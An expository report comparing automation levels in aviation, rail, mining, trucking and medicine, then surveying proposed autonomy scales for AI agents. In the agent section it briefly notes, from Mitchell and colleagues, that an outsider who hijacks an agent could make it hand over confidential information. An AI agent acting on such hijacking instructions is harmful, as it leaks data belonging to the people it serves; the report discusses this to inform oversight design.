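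Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in clear weather. The runway's descent-path beam was out of service, so the crew made a visual approach. The pilot flying was too high and selected an autopilot mode that started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode that did not control speed, though he believed it still would. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots instead of the intended 137 and struck a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers.

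The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late attempt to abandon the landing. It also cited the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough.

In both accidents, the pilots needed to know which functions the automation was still performing. A single autonomy level for the whole aircraft would not have helped them. On the Asiana flight, the autopilot was off, and the autothrottle was engaged but not controlling speed. These two crashes don't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, since flights on which automation prevents a mistake don't produce accident reports.

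### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has created its own levels for aviation AI. They cover newer techniques such as machine learning, but not the conventional autopilots that regulators have already certified.

At EASA's Level 1, the AI assists a human who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the human oversees and can override it at any time. At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority, either with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). By September 2026, EASA (2026) had added a Level 0 for AI that collects and analyses information with no link to a decision.

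Unlike the SAE committee, EASA based its levels partly on industry predictions. It relates the three levels to the "staged approach" that most companies plan to take, so reading them as a sequence is more or less consistent with how EASA presented them.

In February 2020, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* reported that industry expected single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. In May 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* moved single-pilot airliners back five years, to about 2035, and autonomous ones back at least 15 years, to after 2050. EASA described 2035 as a prediction rather than a formal target, and said the earlier timeline had at least prompted it to write guidance early.

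Conventional automation has already departed from the order of the levels. An automatic landing system from the 1960s chooses and carries out actions while pilots watch, much as at Level 2. AI in airliners may still follow that order, but EASA's requirements depend on more than the level. At first, the agency will not accept machine learning in the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, even if the AI only assists.

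The rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

### The study of one pilot in cruise

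Manufacturers have also proposed a smaller change, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turn, and this change could reduce the number needed. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, and that such flights could start in 2027 or 2028.

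Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under current guidance, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new arrangement would leave the other pilot alone for two hours or more.

Rutten and colleagues used interviews, a survey, earlier research and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators to examine whether having one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps would be as safe as having both at the controls. A person who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, the waking pilot was supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, but most participants found this hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency. In one scenario, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot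 returned.

One simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that matched a human at detecting the full range of signs. A pilot flying alone would also be unable to leave for the toilet, which healthy pilots use every two hours or slightly more on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded in 2025 that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that the arrangement is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and the experiments involved few pilots. In one test, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

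They also doubted the financial case, because airlines would have to pay for new systems and training but would save little unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

EASA responded by concentrating its rulemaking on "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two. The agency will consider smaller crews only after such systems are shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flights. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that it had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected Dragonfly, Airbus's advanced automation project, to remain at the research stage for some years.

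Pilots' organisations have campaigned against the change. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Pilots have jobs to protect, but there is some evidence for their concern about fatigue. In a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, nearly 77% of respondents said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit during the previous four weeks (Walsh, 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*). Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but the result still makes it harder to rely on a lone pilot to stay awake. Manufacturers could reply that planned sleep would leave crews less tired.

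### Small planes and drones

Some small aircraft can now finish a flight without a pilot. In May 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved Garmin's emergency Autoland in the Piper M600, a single-engine propeller plane. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It uses satellite navigation, so the runway does not need ILS beams.

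The first emergency use came in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically, and the two pilots, who were still conscious, let it complete the landing.

Regulators could approve this in a small plane decades before pilotless airliners because the alternative was a passenger with no training, who would probably crash. The system can save lives even if it is less reliable than a professional crew. A system that replaced airline pilots would have to be as safe as two trained people on an ordinary flight.

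Drones reached fully automatic flight by another route. In 2001 a Global Hawk, an American military surveillance drone, flew from California to Australia. Its operators direct it with a keyboard and mouse, and it takes off and lands automatically. Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016. Its staff prepare the aircraft and monitor flights from the ground.

These drones could be deployed without single-pilot airliners coming first because they carry no passengers and often have little beneath them, so they put far fewer people at risk. They still need staff, such as the 170 people behind a combat air patrol. EASA noted that the drone industry was pushing to reach the last step sooner, but still expected airliners to proceed in stages.

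### What aviation shows about gradual progress

The strongest support for gradual progress is the way regulators approved automatic landing. Engineers tested the automatic flare before automating the throttle and steering, and airlines gained experience landing in moderate fog before landing in thicker fog. Each stage kept a trained crew in place and produced evidence for the next. EASA applies the same logic when it demands that new cockpit technology be proven with two pilots first.

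Accident reporting also made gradual progress safer. Independent investigators publish findings that manufacturers, airlines and regulators elsewhere can act on. After the Air France crash, pilots around the world received more training in recognising and recovering from stalls. But the process can be too slow. Crews had reported similar sensor failures before the crash, and Air France had begun replacing the sensors but had not yet replaced those on the aircraft that crashed.

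Neither practice depends on a scale of autonomy. Regulators can approve a function for certain conditions, collect evidence and then widen the conditions without saying which level comes next. Waymo similarly adds freeways or a new city while staying at Level 4.

Aviation gives much less support to the claim that people must gradually hand over the whole task. Automatic landing came before automatic take-off, and drones flew entire trips while airliners kept two pilots. Aviation also does not show that ordinary drivers can supervise automation safely during a gradual transition. Airline pilots are regularly tested in simulators, share the work with a colleague and usually have more time to respond. Even the Air France crew had more than four minutes, whereas the Tempe crash unfolded in less than six seconds.

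## Why automation spread unevenly across rail, mining, trucking and medicine

Automatic landing works, but airline crews seldom use it. Forecasts based on autonomy levels don't account for this gap between capability and use, or for differences between sectors. Machines can do whole tasks without a person in rail, mining, trucking and medicine, but these sectors have adopted them at very different rates.

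### Metros and main lines

Railways have their own scale, the Grades of Automation.

| Grade | What the train does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A driver drives by sight, as on a tram |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast | A driver drives |
| 2 | Accelerates and brakes between stations | A driver watches the track, works the doors and handles emergencies |
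| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | An attendant on board works the doors and handles emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the whole service | Nobody needs to be on board |

The first Grade 4 metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Rail UK. The International Association of Public Transport's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of such lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km and 9% for the same year. By either count, about nine-tenths of the world's metro length still had staff on every train 42 years after the Kobe line opened.

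Forecasts of driverless metros have been much better than forecasts of driverless cars. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported a forecast that was exceeded two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) was too optimistic. It expected the length of automated metro lines to triple from 1,026 km in 2018 by 2023, but the length only slightly more than doubled. Even so, UITP based that forecast on projects that cities had already confirmed, which are a better guide to deployment than an autonomy level.

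Two grades of automation can coexist on one network for years. The Paris metro's operator, RATP (2016), reported that 90% of the network was at Grade 2, although it had opened the unattended Line 14 in 1998. RATP's *Metro and RER increasing passenger capacity and safety* describes how it fully automated Line 1, then more than a century old, in 2012 without a major interruption to traffic, so old tunnels were not an absolute barrier.

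A crowded metro gets much of the benefit of automation at Grade 2, because a computer that brakes consistently lets trains run closer together. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since it opened in 1968. At peak times the line runs a train about every 100 seconds with a driver in each cab, while Line 14 runs one every 85 seconds with nobody in charge on board. Removing the driver also saves only one wage for several hundred passengers on a train, compared with one wage for every one or two passengers in a taxi.

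A person still drives the trains on most main lines. These trains cross roads, share track with freight and belong to many operators, whereas metro trains usually run in their own tunnels or on fenced track under a single operator. The mining company Rio Tinto is an exception. It has run ore trains with nobody on board over long distances in Western Australia since 2018, and it owns the mines, the trains and the track.

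### Trucks in mines

Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, sold the first commercial driverless haulage system for mines in 2008 (Komatsu, 2026). A control room directs the trucks along mapped routes, and the mine restricts who may enter the area. These trucks would be Level 4 under SAE's definitions, and mines reached that point without a Level 3 stage.

Mines adopted driverless haul trucks slowly for 15 years and then quickly. In May 2023 the data company GlobalData knew of nearly 1,600 at surface mines, 975 of them in Australia (S&P Global, 2023). The total rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 a year later, according to iChongqing's *From Test Grounds to Worksites, China Scales Up Real-world Deployment* (2026). It reached 5,684 by July 2026, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), though this figure includes trucks equipped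 to run without drivers that do not yet do so.

China accounted for almost all the recent growth in autonomous mining trucks. Mining Technology's *China global leader autonomous surface mining trucks* put China's fleet at 562 in 2024 and 2,090 in 2025, and GlobalData counted 3,843 in 2026. The fleet elsewhere grew by only about 6% in 2026. The technology had worked in Australia for well over a decade before Chinese mines bought it in large numbers. They bought mostly from Chinese makers such as Tonly and LGMG, whose trucks tend to be smaller and cheaper than Komatsu's.

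Even mining is far from fully automated. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* estimated that 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, loaders and surface drills were autonomous or ready to be. It put the share for haul trucks in Australia at "well over 10%".

### Trucks on public roads

In December 2021 the American developer TuSimple ran a truck on Interstate 10 in Arizona with nobody on board, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple completes 39-mile driverless run in China traffic*. TuSimple later laid off 300 people, most of them in the US. Regular driverless freight on American motorways began only in May 2025, when Aurora started a service in Texas.

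Within about two weeks, Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Paccar was worried about prototype parts, Trucking Dive reported. By February 2026, 10 of Aurora's 30 trucks were running with no one on board (Internet Info Agency, 2026). In July it had 25 trucks operating and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. It lost $270 million for the quarter on revenue of $2 million.

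Kodiak, a competitor, first found customers away from the motorway. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in late 2025 that 10 of Kodiak's driverless trucks were working for Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand to oil wells, largely on private roads. Kodiak had not yet launched its driverless long-haul service in September 2026, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the safety case was 93% complete and the launch was due by the end of the year.

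Chinese law still required a person in the cabin of a heavy truck in late 2025, according to Switch TV's *China’s driverless lorries are on the move but are the roads ready*. Developers have looked for other ways to save wages. Kargobot, for instance, runs convoys in which one human driver leads several self-driving trucks, according to The Driven's *Electric trucks in China have already ditched diesel* (2026). No single level describes such a convoy, since the first truck has a driver and the others may not need one.

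Supervised driving can also save labour. IDTechEx, a consultancy, describes an 800 km route from Nanchang to Shanghai on which trucks used to carry two drivers. With an advanced Level 2 system from the Chinese company Inceptio, each truck now carries one, which cuts labour costs by about half. This Level 2 truck saves more labour than a Level 4 truck with an observer in the cab. Its safety is harder to judge, because one person must now supervise the system for the whole route and, by Bainbridge's argument, their attention is likely to fade.

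Small unmanned delivery vehicles have spread much faster than unmanned heavy trucks. China had 47,000 of the delivery vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 10,000 in 2024, and more than 100 cities allowed them on public roads, according to China Daily (2026).

### Surgery and diagnosis

In 2017, roboticists led by Guang-Zhong Yang proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 to 5. The idea came from autonomous vehicles, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar scale to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, including new versions of older machines.

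| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3, Conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4, High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little intervention | 0 |
| 5, Full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 |

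Da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is still at Level 1 more than 25 years after the FDA first cleared it. The surgeon controls every movement from a console, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

The FDA did not clear the seven more autonomous robots in order of level. It cleared the first versions of two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011, a year before it cleared any of the Level 2 robots. Lee and colleagues graded recent versions, so the early models may have been less capable, but both had narrow jobs, one harvesting hair follicles for transplants and the other guiding needles for prostate biopsies.

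Specialists also disagree about the levels. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for hip and knee replacements at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put such robots at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes the tissue while the surgeon supervises. They call pacemakers and implanted defibrillators Level 5 "in all but name", since these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. If so, medicine reached the top level decades before it had surgical robots. Selling a supervised version first was never practical, because no clinician could stand by for every heartbeat.

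Diagnostic software was automated differently from surgical robots. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to read the images. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. The FDA has since cleared other programs of the same kind.

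Yet Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* that no current medical AI agent fully reaches the top of their three-level scale. IDx-DR does one step of a clinical workflow without a doctor, but the top level covers the whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the next appointment.

The FDA could accept more autonomy in eye screening than in robotic surgery partly because screening mistakes are easier to correct. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and a later test may catch a missed case, though some patients could lose sight in the meantime. A robot that cuts the wrong tissue does harm at once. Screening software also saves more labour because it replaces a specialist's reading, while a surgeon who has to stay and supervise a robot saves little or no time.

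Regulation could widen the gap. The FDA treats all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices, and the surgeon has to approve what the more autonomous ones do. Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA would put Level 4 robots in its high-risk class, where approval takes longer and costs the manufacturer more. Hospitals using those robots would still have to pay the surgeon.

### Why some sectors moved faster

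Automation is easier on closed sites because the owner can keep people out, map every route and change the roads to suit the machines. Mines were automated before motorways and metros before main lines, and Kodiak's trucks worked on private roads before its planned long-haul service.

China's driverless delivery vehicles use public roads, so automation does not require a closed site if the possible harm is small. A loaded American truck may weigh 36 tonnes and travel at 105 km/h, which gives it more than 100 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne delivery vehicle at 40 km/h. The smaller vehicle can also stop quickly when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and it carries no passengers.

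Adoption also depends on whether one organisation gets the savings and bears the risks. A mining company owns the site and the trucks, employs the drivers and pays for most accidents. It has a lot to gain from automation because haul trucks typically account for 40% to 60% of a mine's operating costs, according to CCE Online News. On a motorway, the developer, the truck maker, the haulier and other road users have different interests. Paccar's caution was reasonable because it would have gained little from an empty cab but could have shared the blame for a crash.

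Automation is more valuable for machines that can work all day, because human drivers need rest. Aurora drove 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, longer than the 11 hours American law allows a human driver at the wheel. Aurora (2025) told investors that its busiest driverless truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month. The company says its trucks can cover twice the industry's average annual mileage.

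Automation spreads faster when there are fewer buyers, because one decision can automate a whole mine. Pitts (2026) describes the conversion of a 33-truck fleet at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona. A carmaker would have to persuade 33 households to buy as many automated vehicles, and most would wait until they needed a new car.

Long-lived equipment slows adoption, but it only partly explains why automation spread unevenly. Trains last for decades, but even new metro lines have mostly opened with staff on board. By a rough calculation from UITP's figures, only about 10% of the metro length added between 2013 and 2020 was at Grade 4.

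Unions and regulators can delay automation or change its form, though the evidence for this is thinner. The Teamsters, who represent American truck drivers, backed two California bills to require a person in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. China's rule requiring occupied cabs had a clearer effect, encouraging developers to build convoys and improve supervised systems.

The causes of uneven automation overlap too much for four industries to show which matters most. Mines are closed sites, have single owners and run through the night, so any of these three traits could explain why they adopted automation faster.

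### When automation pays

A simple condition brings most of these causes together. For the person or company deciding whether to buy, automation pays when

labour saved + extra output > equipment + supervision + expected liability

with every term in dollars per machine per year. Equipment includes maintenance and the purchase price spread over the machine's life. Supervision includes remote staff, technicians and anyone who still has to be on board. Expected liability is the chance of each kind of accident multiplied by what the buyer would have to pay for it, minus the same sum for a human driver.

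The figures below are invented and deliberately round.

| Per year | Mine truck | Robotaxi | Private car with Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $600,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Extra output | $200,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Equipment | $250,000 | $45,000 | $2,000 |
| Supervision | $100,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Expected liability | $50,000 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Balance | +$400,000 | +$30,000 | −$1,500 |

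The mine truck runs day and night, so it replaces four drivers at $150,000 each. It also works an extra 500 hours a year, worth $400 an hour. The robotaxi replaces three daily shifts at $40,000 each. The private car replaces no paid driver. Its only benefit is 100 hours in which the owner can look away from the road, which the owner values at $10 an hour. The carmaker accepts liability while the feature is driving and includes the cost in the price.

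Automation at the same level can be profitable in one use and unprofitable in another. Suppose the Level 4 taxi works only one shift a day. It saves $40,000 in wages but still needs $45,000 of equipment, and supervision and liability fall to $15,000, so it loses $20,000 a year. It breaks even at 1.8 shifts a day. A private owner who used the same equipment for 400 hours a year would spend at least $45,000 to gain free time worth $4,000.

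A Level 3 feature could also be worth buying if it worked at normal motorway speeds. The owner might then use it for 300 hours and value it at $3,000, which is $500 more than it costs. The level and equipment would be the same, but the operational domain would be broader. This is consistent with the short commercial life of Level 3 cars that worked only in slow traffic.

Paying an observer can make automation unprofitable even when the vehicle drives itself. If the mine truck needed an observer on every shift, at the same pay as a driver, annual supervision costs would rise by $600,000 and the truck would lose $200,000 a year.

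CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that the self-driving truck company Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile when customers own the trucks and subscribe to its driving system. If a human driver costs $1 a mile in wages and benefits, the haulier saves less than 15 cents a mile. For a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year, that is less than $15,000, which a few breakdowns could wipe out. The case is much better at 200,000 miles, because the saving doubles and the haulier spreads the cost of the truck over twice the distance.

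Aurora's plan depends on those extra miles. It expects 200 driverless trucks to bring in about $80 million a year from its full haulage service, or $400,000 each. At its target price for that service, a little over $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive nearly 200,000 miles a year. The plan would fail if the trucks spent half their time waiting at depots, even if they were at Level 4 and worked perfectly.

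### Delays or different paths?

One could argue that these sectors are on a common path and differ only in timing, since equipment gets cheaper, regulators gain confidence, and old machines wear out. There is good evidence for this. Grade 4 lines made up about 10% of newly added metro length from 2013 to 2020 and about 31% from 2020 to 2023, calculated from UITP's figures, though conversions of old lines inflate both shares slightly. Aurora expects its latest hardware to cost less than half as much as the previous generation.

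These trends are better evidence that sectors will end up at a similar level of automation than that they will get there the same way. Mines went from a driver in every truck to no drivers, and pacemakers never had a supervised stage. Even if every sector eventually reached the top of its scale, a forecaster who expected each to pass through the middle levels would often be wrong.

New purchases help distinguish a delay in automation from a lasting difference, because old machines reflect earlier decisions. London replaced every train on the Victoria line between 2009 and 2011 and again chose trains with drivers' cabs. Unattended metros had existed for almost 30 years by then, so the age of the equipment cannot explain that choice. The cost of altering old stations and opposition from unions might.

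Another test is whether a buyer would automate if the equipment were free. In the example above, the owner of the Level 3 car would then gain $500 a year instead of losing $1,500, so falling prices could bring the feature back. A free robot that cuts tissue while a surgeon watches would still save little of the surgeon's time. Hospitals would need another reason to use it, such as better results for patients or a rule that let one surgeon supervise several operations.

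If China let heavy trucks run with empty cabins, the response of hauliers would also help show whether the present arrangement is a delay on the way to driverless trucking or a different form of automation. Removing most of their drivers within a few years would suggest a delay, while keeping their convoys and supervised trucks because these were cheaper would suggest a different form.

The delay argument also needs a prediction with a date and a number, such as that at least half of the metro length opened between 2030 and 2035 will operate at Grade 4.

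## The autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

The scales for trains and surgical robots each cover one kind of work, but a single AI agent may both fix software and book flights. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed many scales for ranking such agents. Several borrow from the driving levels. The scales rank quite different things, though, and only a few imply that agents will move through the levels in order.

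### What counts as an agent

A working definition of an AI agent is a system that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition.

Even the leading AI companies define agents differently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts a system as an agent only if the AI model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that handles every refund request in the same five steps, with a model filling in the details, arguably fits OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task for its owner. It does not fit Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the process in advance.

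The meaning of "autonomy" is also unclear. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes definitions based on the absence of human oversight from those based on the ability to act in a complex environment. It quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. By that definition, a Waymo taxi is not autonomous because it cannot decide to leave its service area.

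### Six scales and what they rank

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's role, while Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had named theirs after the AI's role in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) bases its levels on the SAE levels. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025), ranks agents by how far the model controls the program around it. OpenAI presented five stages to its staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has since published four levels of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent reproduce.

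| Scale | What it ranks | Levels, lowest to highest | Does it predict an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 operator, 2 collaborator, 3 consultant, 4 approver, 5 observer | No |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 0 no AI, 1 tool, 2 consultant, 3 collaborator, 4 expert, 5 agent | Only the order in which levels become possible |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the AI does without direction | 0 none, 1 restricted, 2 partial, 3 intermediate, 4 high, 5 full | No |
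| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Simple processor, router, tool call, multi-step agent, fully autonomous agent | No, but they oppose building the last |
| OpenAI | What AI can achieve | 1 chatbots, 2 reasoners, 3 agents, 4 innovators, 5 organisations | Yes |
| OECD | Who decides on each action | Human support, human in the loop, human on the loop, human out of the loop | No |

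The labels are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of the DeepMind scale and to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

The OECD's levels resemble part of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement.

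### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Their example uses one agent, with the same model, tools and request throughout. The request comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At Level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. At Level 2 the user and agent divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over. At Level 3 the agent does most of the planning and research but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. At Level 4 the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to get past a login screen. At Level 5 the agent produces the report alone, and the user has only an activity log and an emergency off switch.

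A developer could release the same software at any of these levels, so the scale doesn't predict the order in which levels will be deployed. A very capable agent can stay at Level 1, while a simple one that only does calculations can run unsupervised.

Their proposed test partly undermines this separation of autonomy from capability. Testers first run the agent without a user. If it falls short of a pass mark, they increase the user's involvement until it passes, first letting the user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on. With a pass mark of 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at Level 3. But an agent may fail the first round because it can't do the task or because its developer made it wait for approval, and the score alone doesn't show which.

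Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not predict a sequence either. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, limited in its capabilities and reliably aligned with human aims. They also rate agents on efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go.

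Claude scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Waymo's car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same measures. Neither outranks the other under the dominance rule, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but can do fewer kinds of work.

### The case against the top level

At the lowest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, a router, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent, it also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

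Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints. They say more can go wrong as people give up more control. An early mistake can spread through later steps, and an outsider who hijacks an agent could make it hand over confidential information. They prefer systems that leave people some control.

The argument is conceptual and draws on research papers, product marketing and news reports rather than measurements of harm. The scale is also an imperfect guide to risk. An agent limited to functions a programmer wrote could do enormous damage if one of them deletes customer records, while an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer might do no harm. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the design of the oversight determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can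 undo it depends on the action itself.

### Capability as a ceiling

Morris and colleagues loosely tie autonomy to capability. They rank AI by performance, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman", and separate narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range. They then estimate which abilities "unlock" each autonomy level.

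"Levels of AGI" predicts that AI can become a consultant once a narrow system matches the median skilled adult. It predicts that the top level, a fully autonomous agent, will be likely only when general AI performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults.

If *c* is a system's capability and *U(c)* is the highest autonomy level it unlocks, the claim is roughly that the system's actual level *a* satisfies

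*a* ≤ *U(c)*

This is a ceiling on what can work well and does not predict what people will use. Even if Level 5 cars were common, a driving school would still want a car without automation. Forecasting deployment from the ceiling also requires assuming that people will soon choose *a* = *U(c)*, which airlines have not done with automatic landing.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy its organisation allows. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it.

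### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's stages come closest to a forecast. In July 2024 its executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2, where AI can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Bloomberg reported that the company planned to use the levels to track its progress and considered them unfinished.

Two months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that plans before it answers. Chief executive Sam Altman said that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He was claiming that one stage helps bring about the next, which goes further than listing them in order. The claim is plausible, since an agent that reasons badly is likely to get lost in a long task.

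The order of the later steps is less well supported. Conversation and reasoning are abilities, but acting on someone's behalf is a way of working, invention is a result, and doing an organisation's work is a matter of scale. An AI system might help a scientist invent something in an afternoon before any system can work alone for several days, in which case Level 4 would come before Level 3.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the five-stage list seemed to imply steady progress but that OpenAI might skip a level or two. She added that AGI, the company's stated goal, was not on the list. Gizmodo reported that by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, was saying it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". His claim can't be checked against the scale because none of its five stages is identified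 as AGI.

### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent works for about an hour in a separate copy of the software, where it reads the code, plans and writes a repair, and runs tests until they pass. The developer can stop it at any time, and it must ask before releasing the repair to customers. In a second version of this example, the same agent must ask before every command.

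The table shows where each version seems to belong. Most of the placements are a matter of judgement.

| Scale | Asks only before release | Asks before every command |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4, approver | 1 or 2, depending on who plans |
| Morris and colleagues | 4, expert | 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3, intermediate | 2, partial |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agent | Fully autonomous agent |
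| OpenAI | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| OECD | On the loop for edits, in the loop for release | In the loop |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Capability 4 of 5 | Capability 4 of 5 |

Adding the approvals lowers the agent's level on the scales that rank human involvement but doesn't change it on those that rank capability or program structure. Someone who says that agents have "reached Level 4" could therefore mean that they have become more capable or that people have stopped checking them, and a forecaster would need different evidence for each.

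Mitchell and colleagues' table puts both versions at the top level because the model writes and runs code. Their written definition is narrower because it requires code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a copy of the software might not qualify. By the table's definition, their argument would rule out ordinary coding agents, even when a person approves every command.

OpenAI's stages are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that press accounts of Level 3 differ. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the company's document described agents as "systems that can take actions", which would put the coding agent at Level 3. Bloomberg's account says agents can spend several days acting for a user, so the coding agent may not qualify, because it works for an hour.

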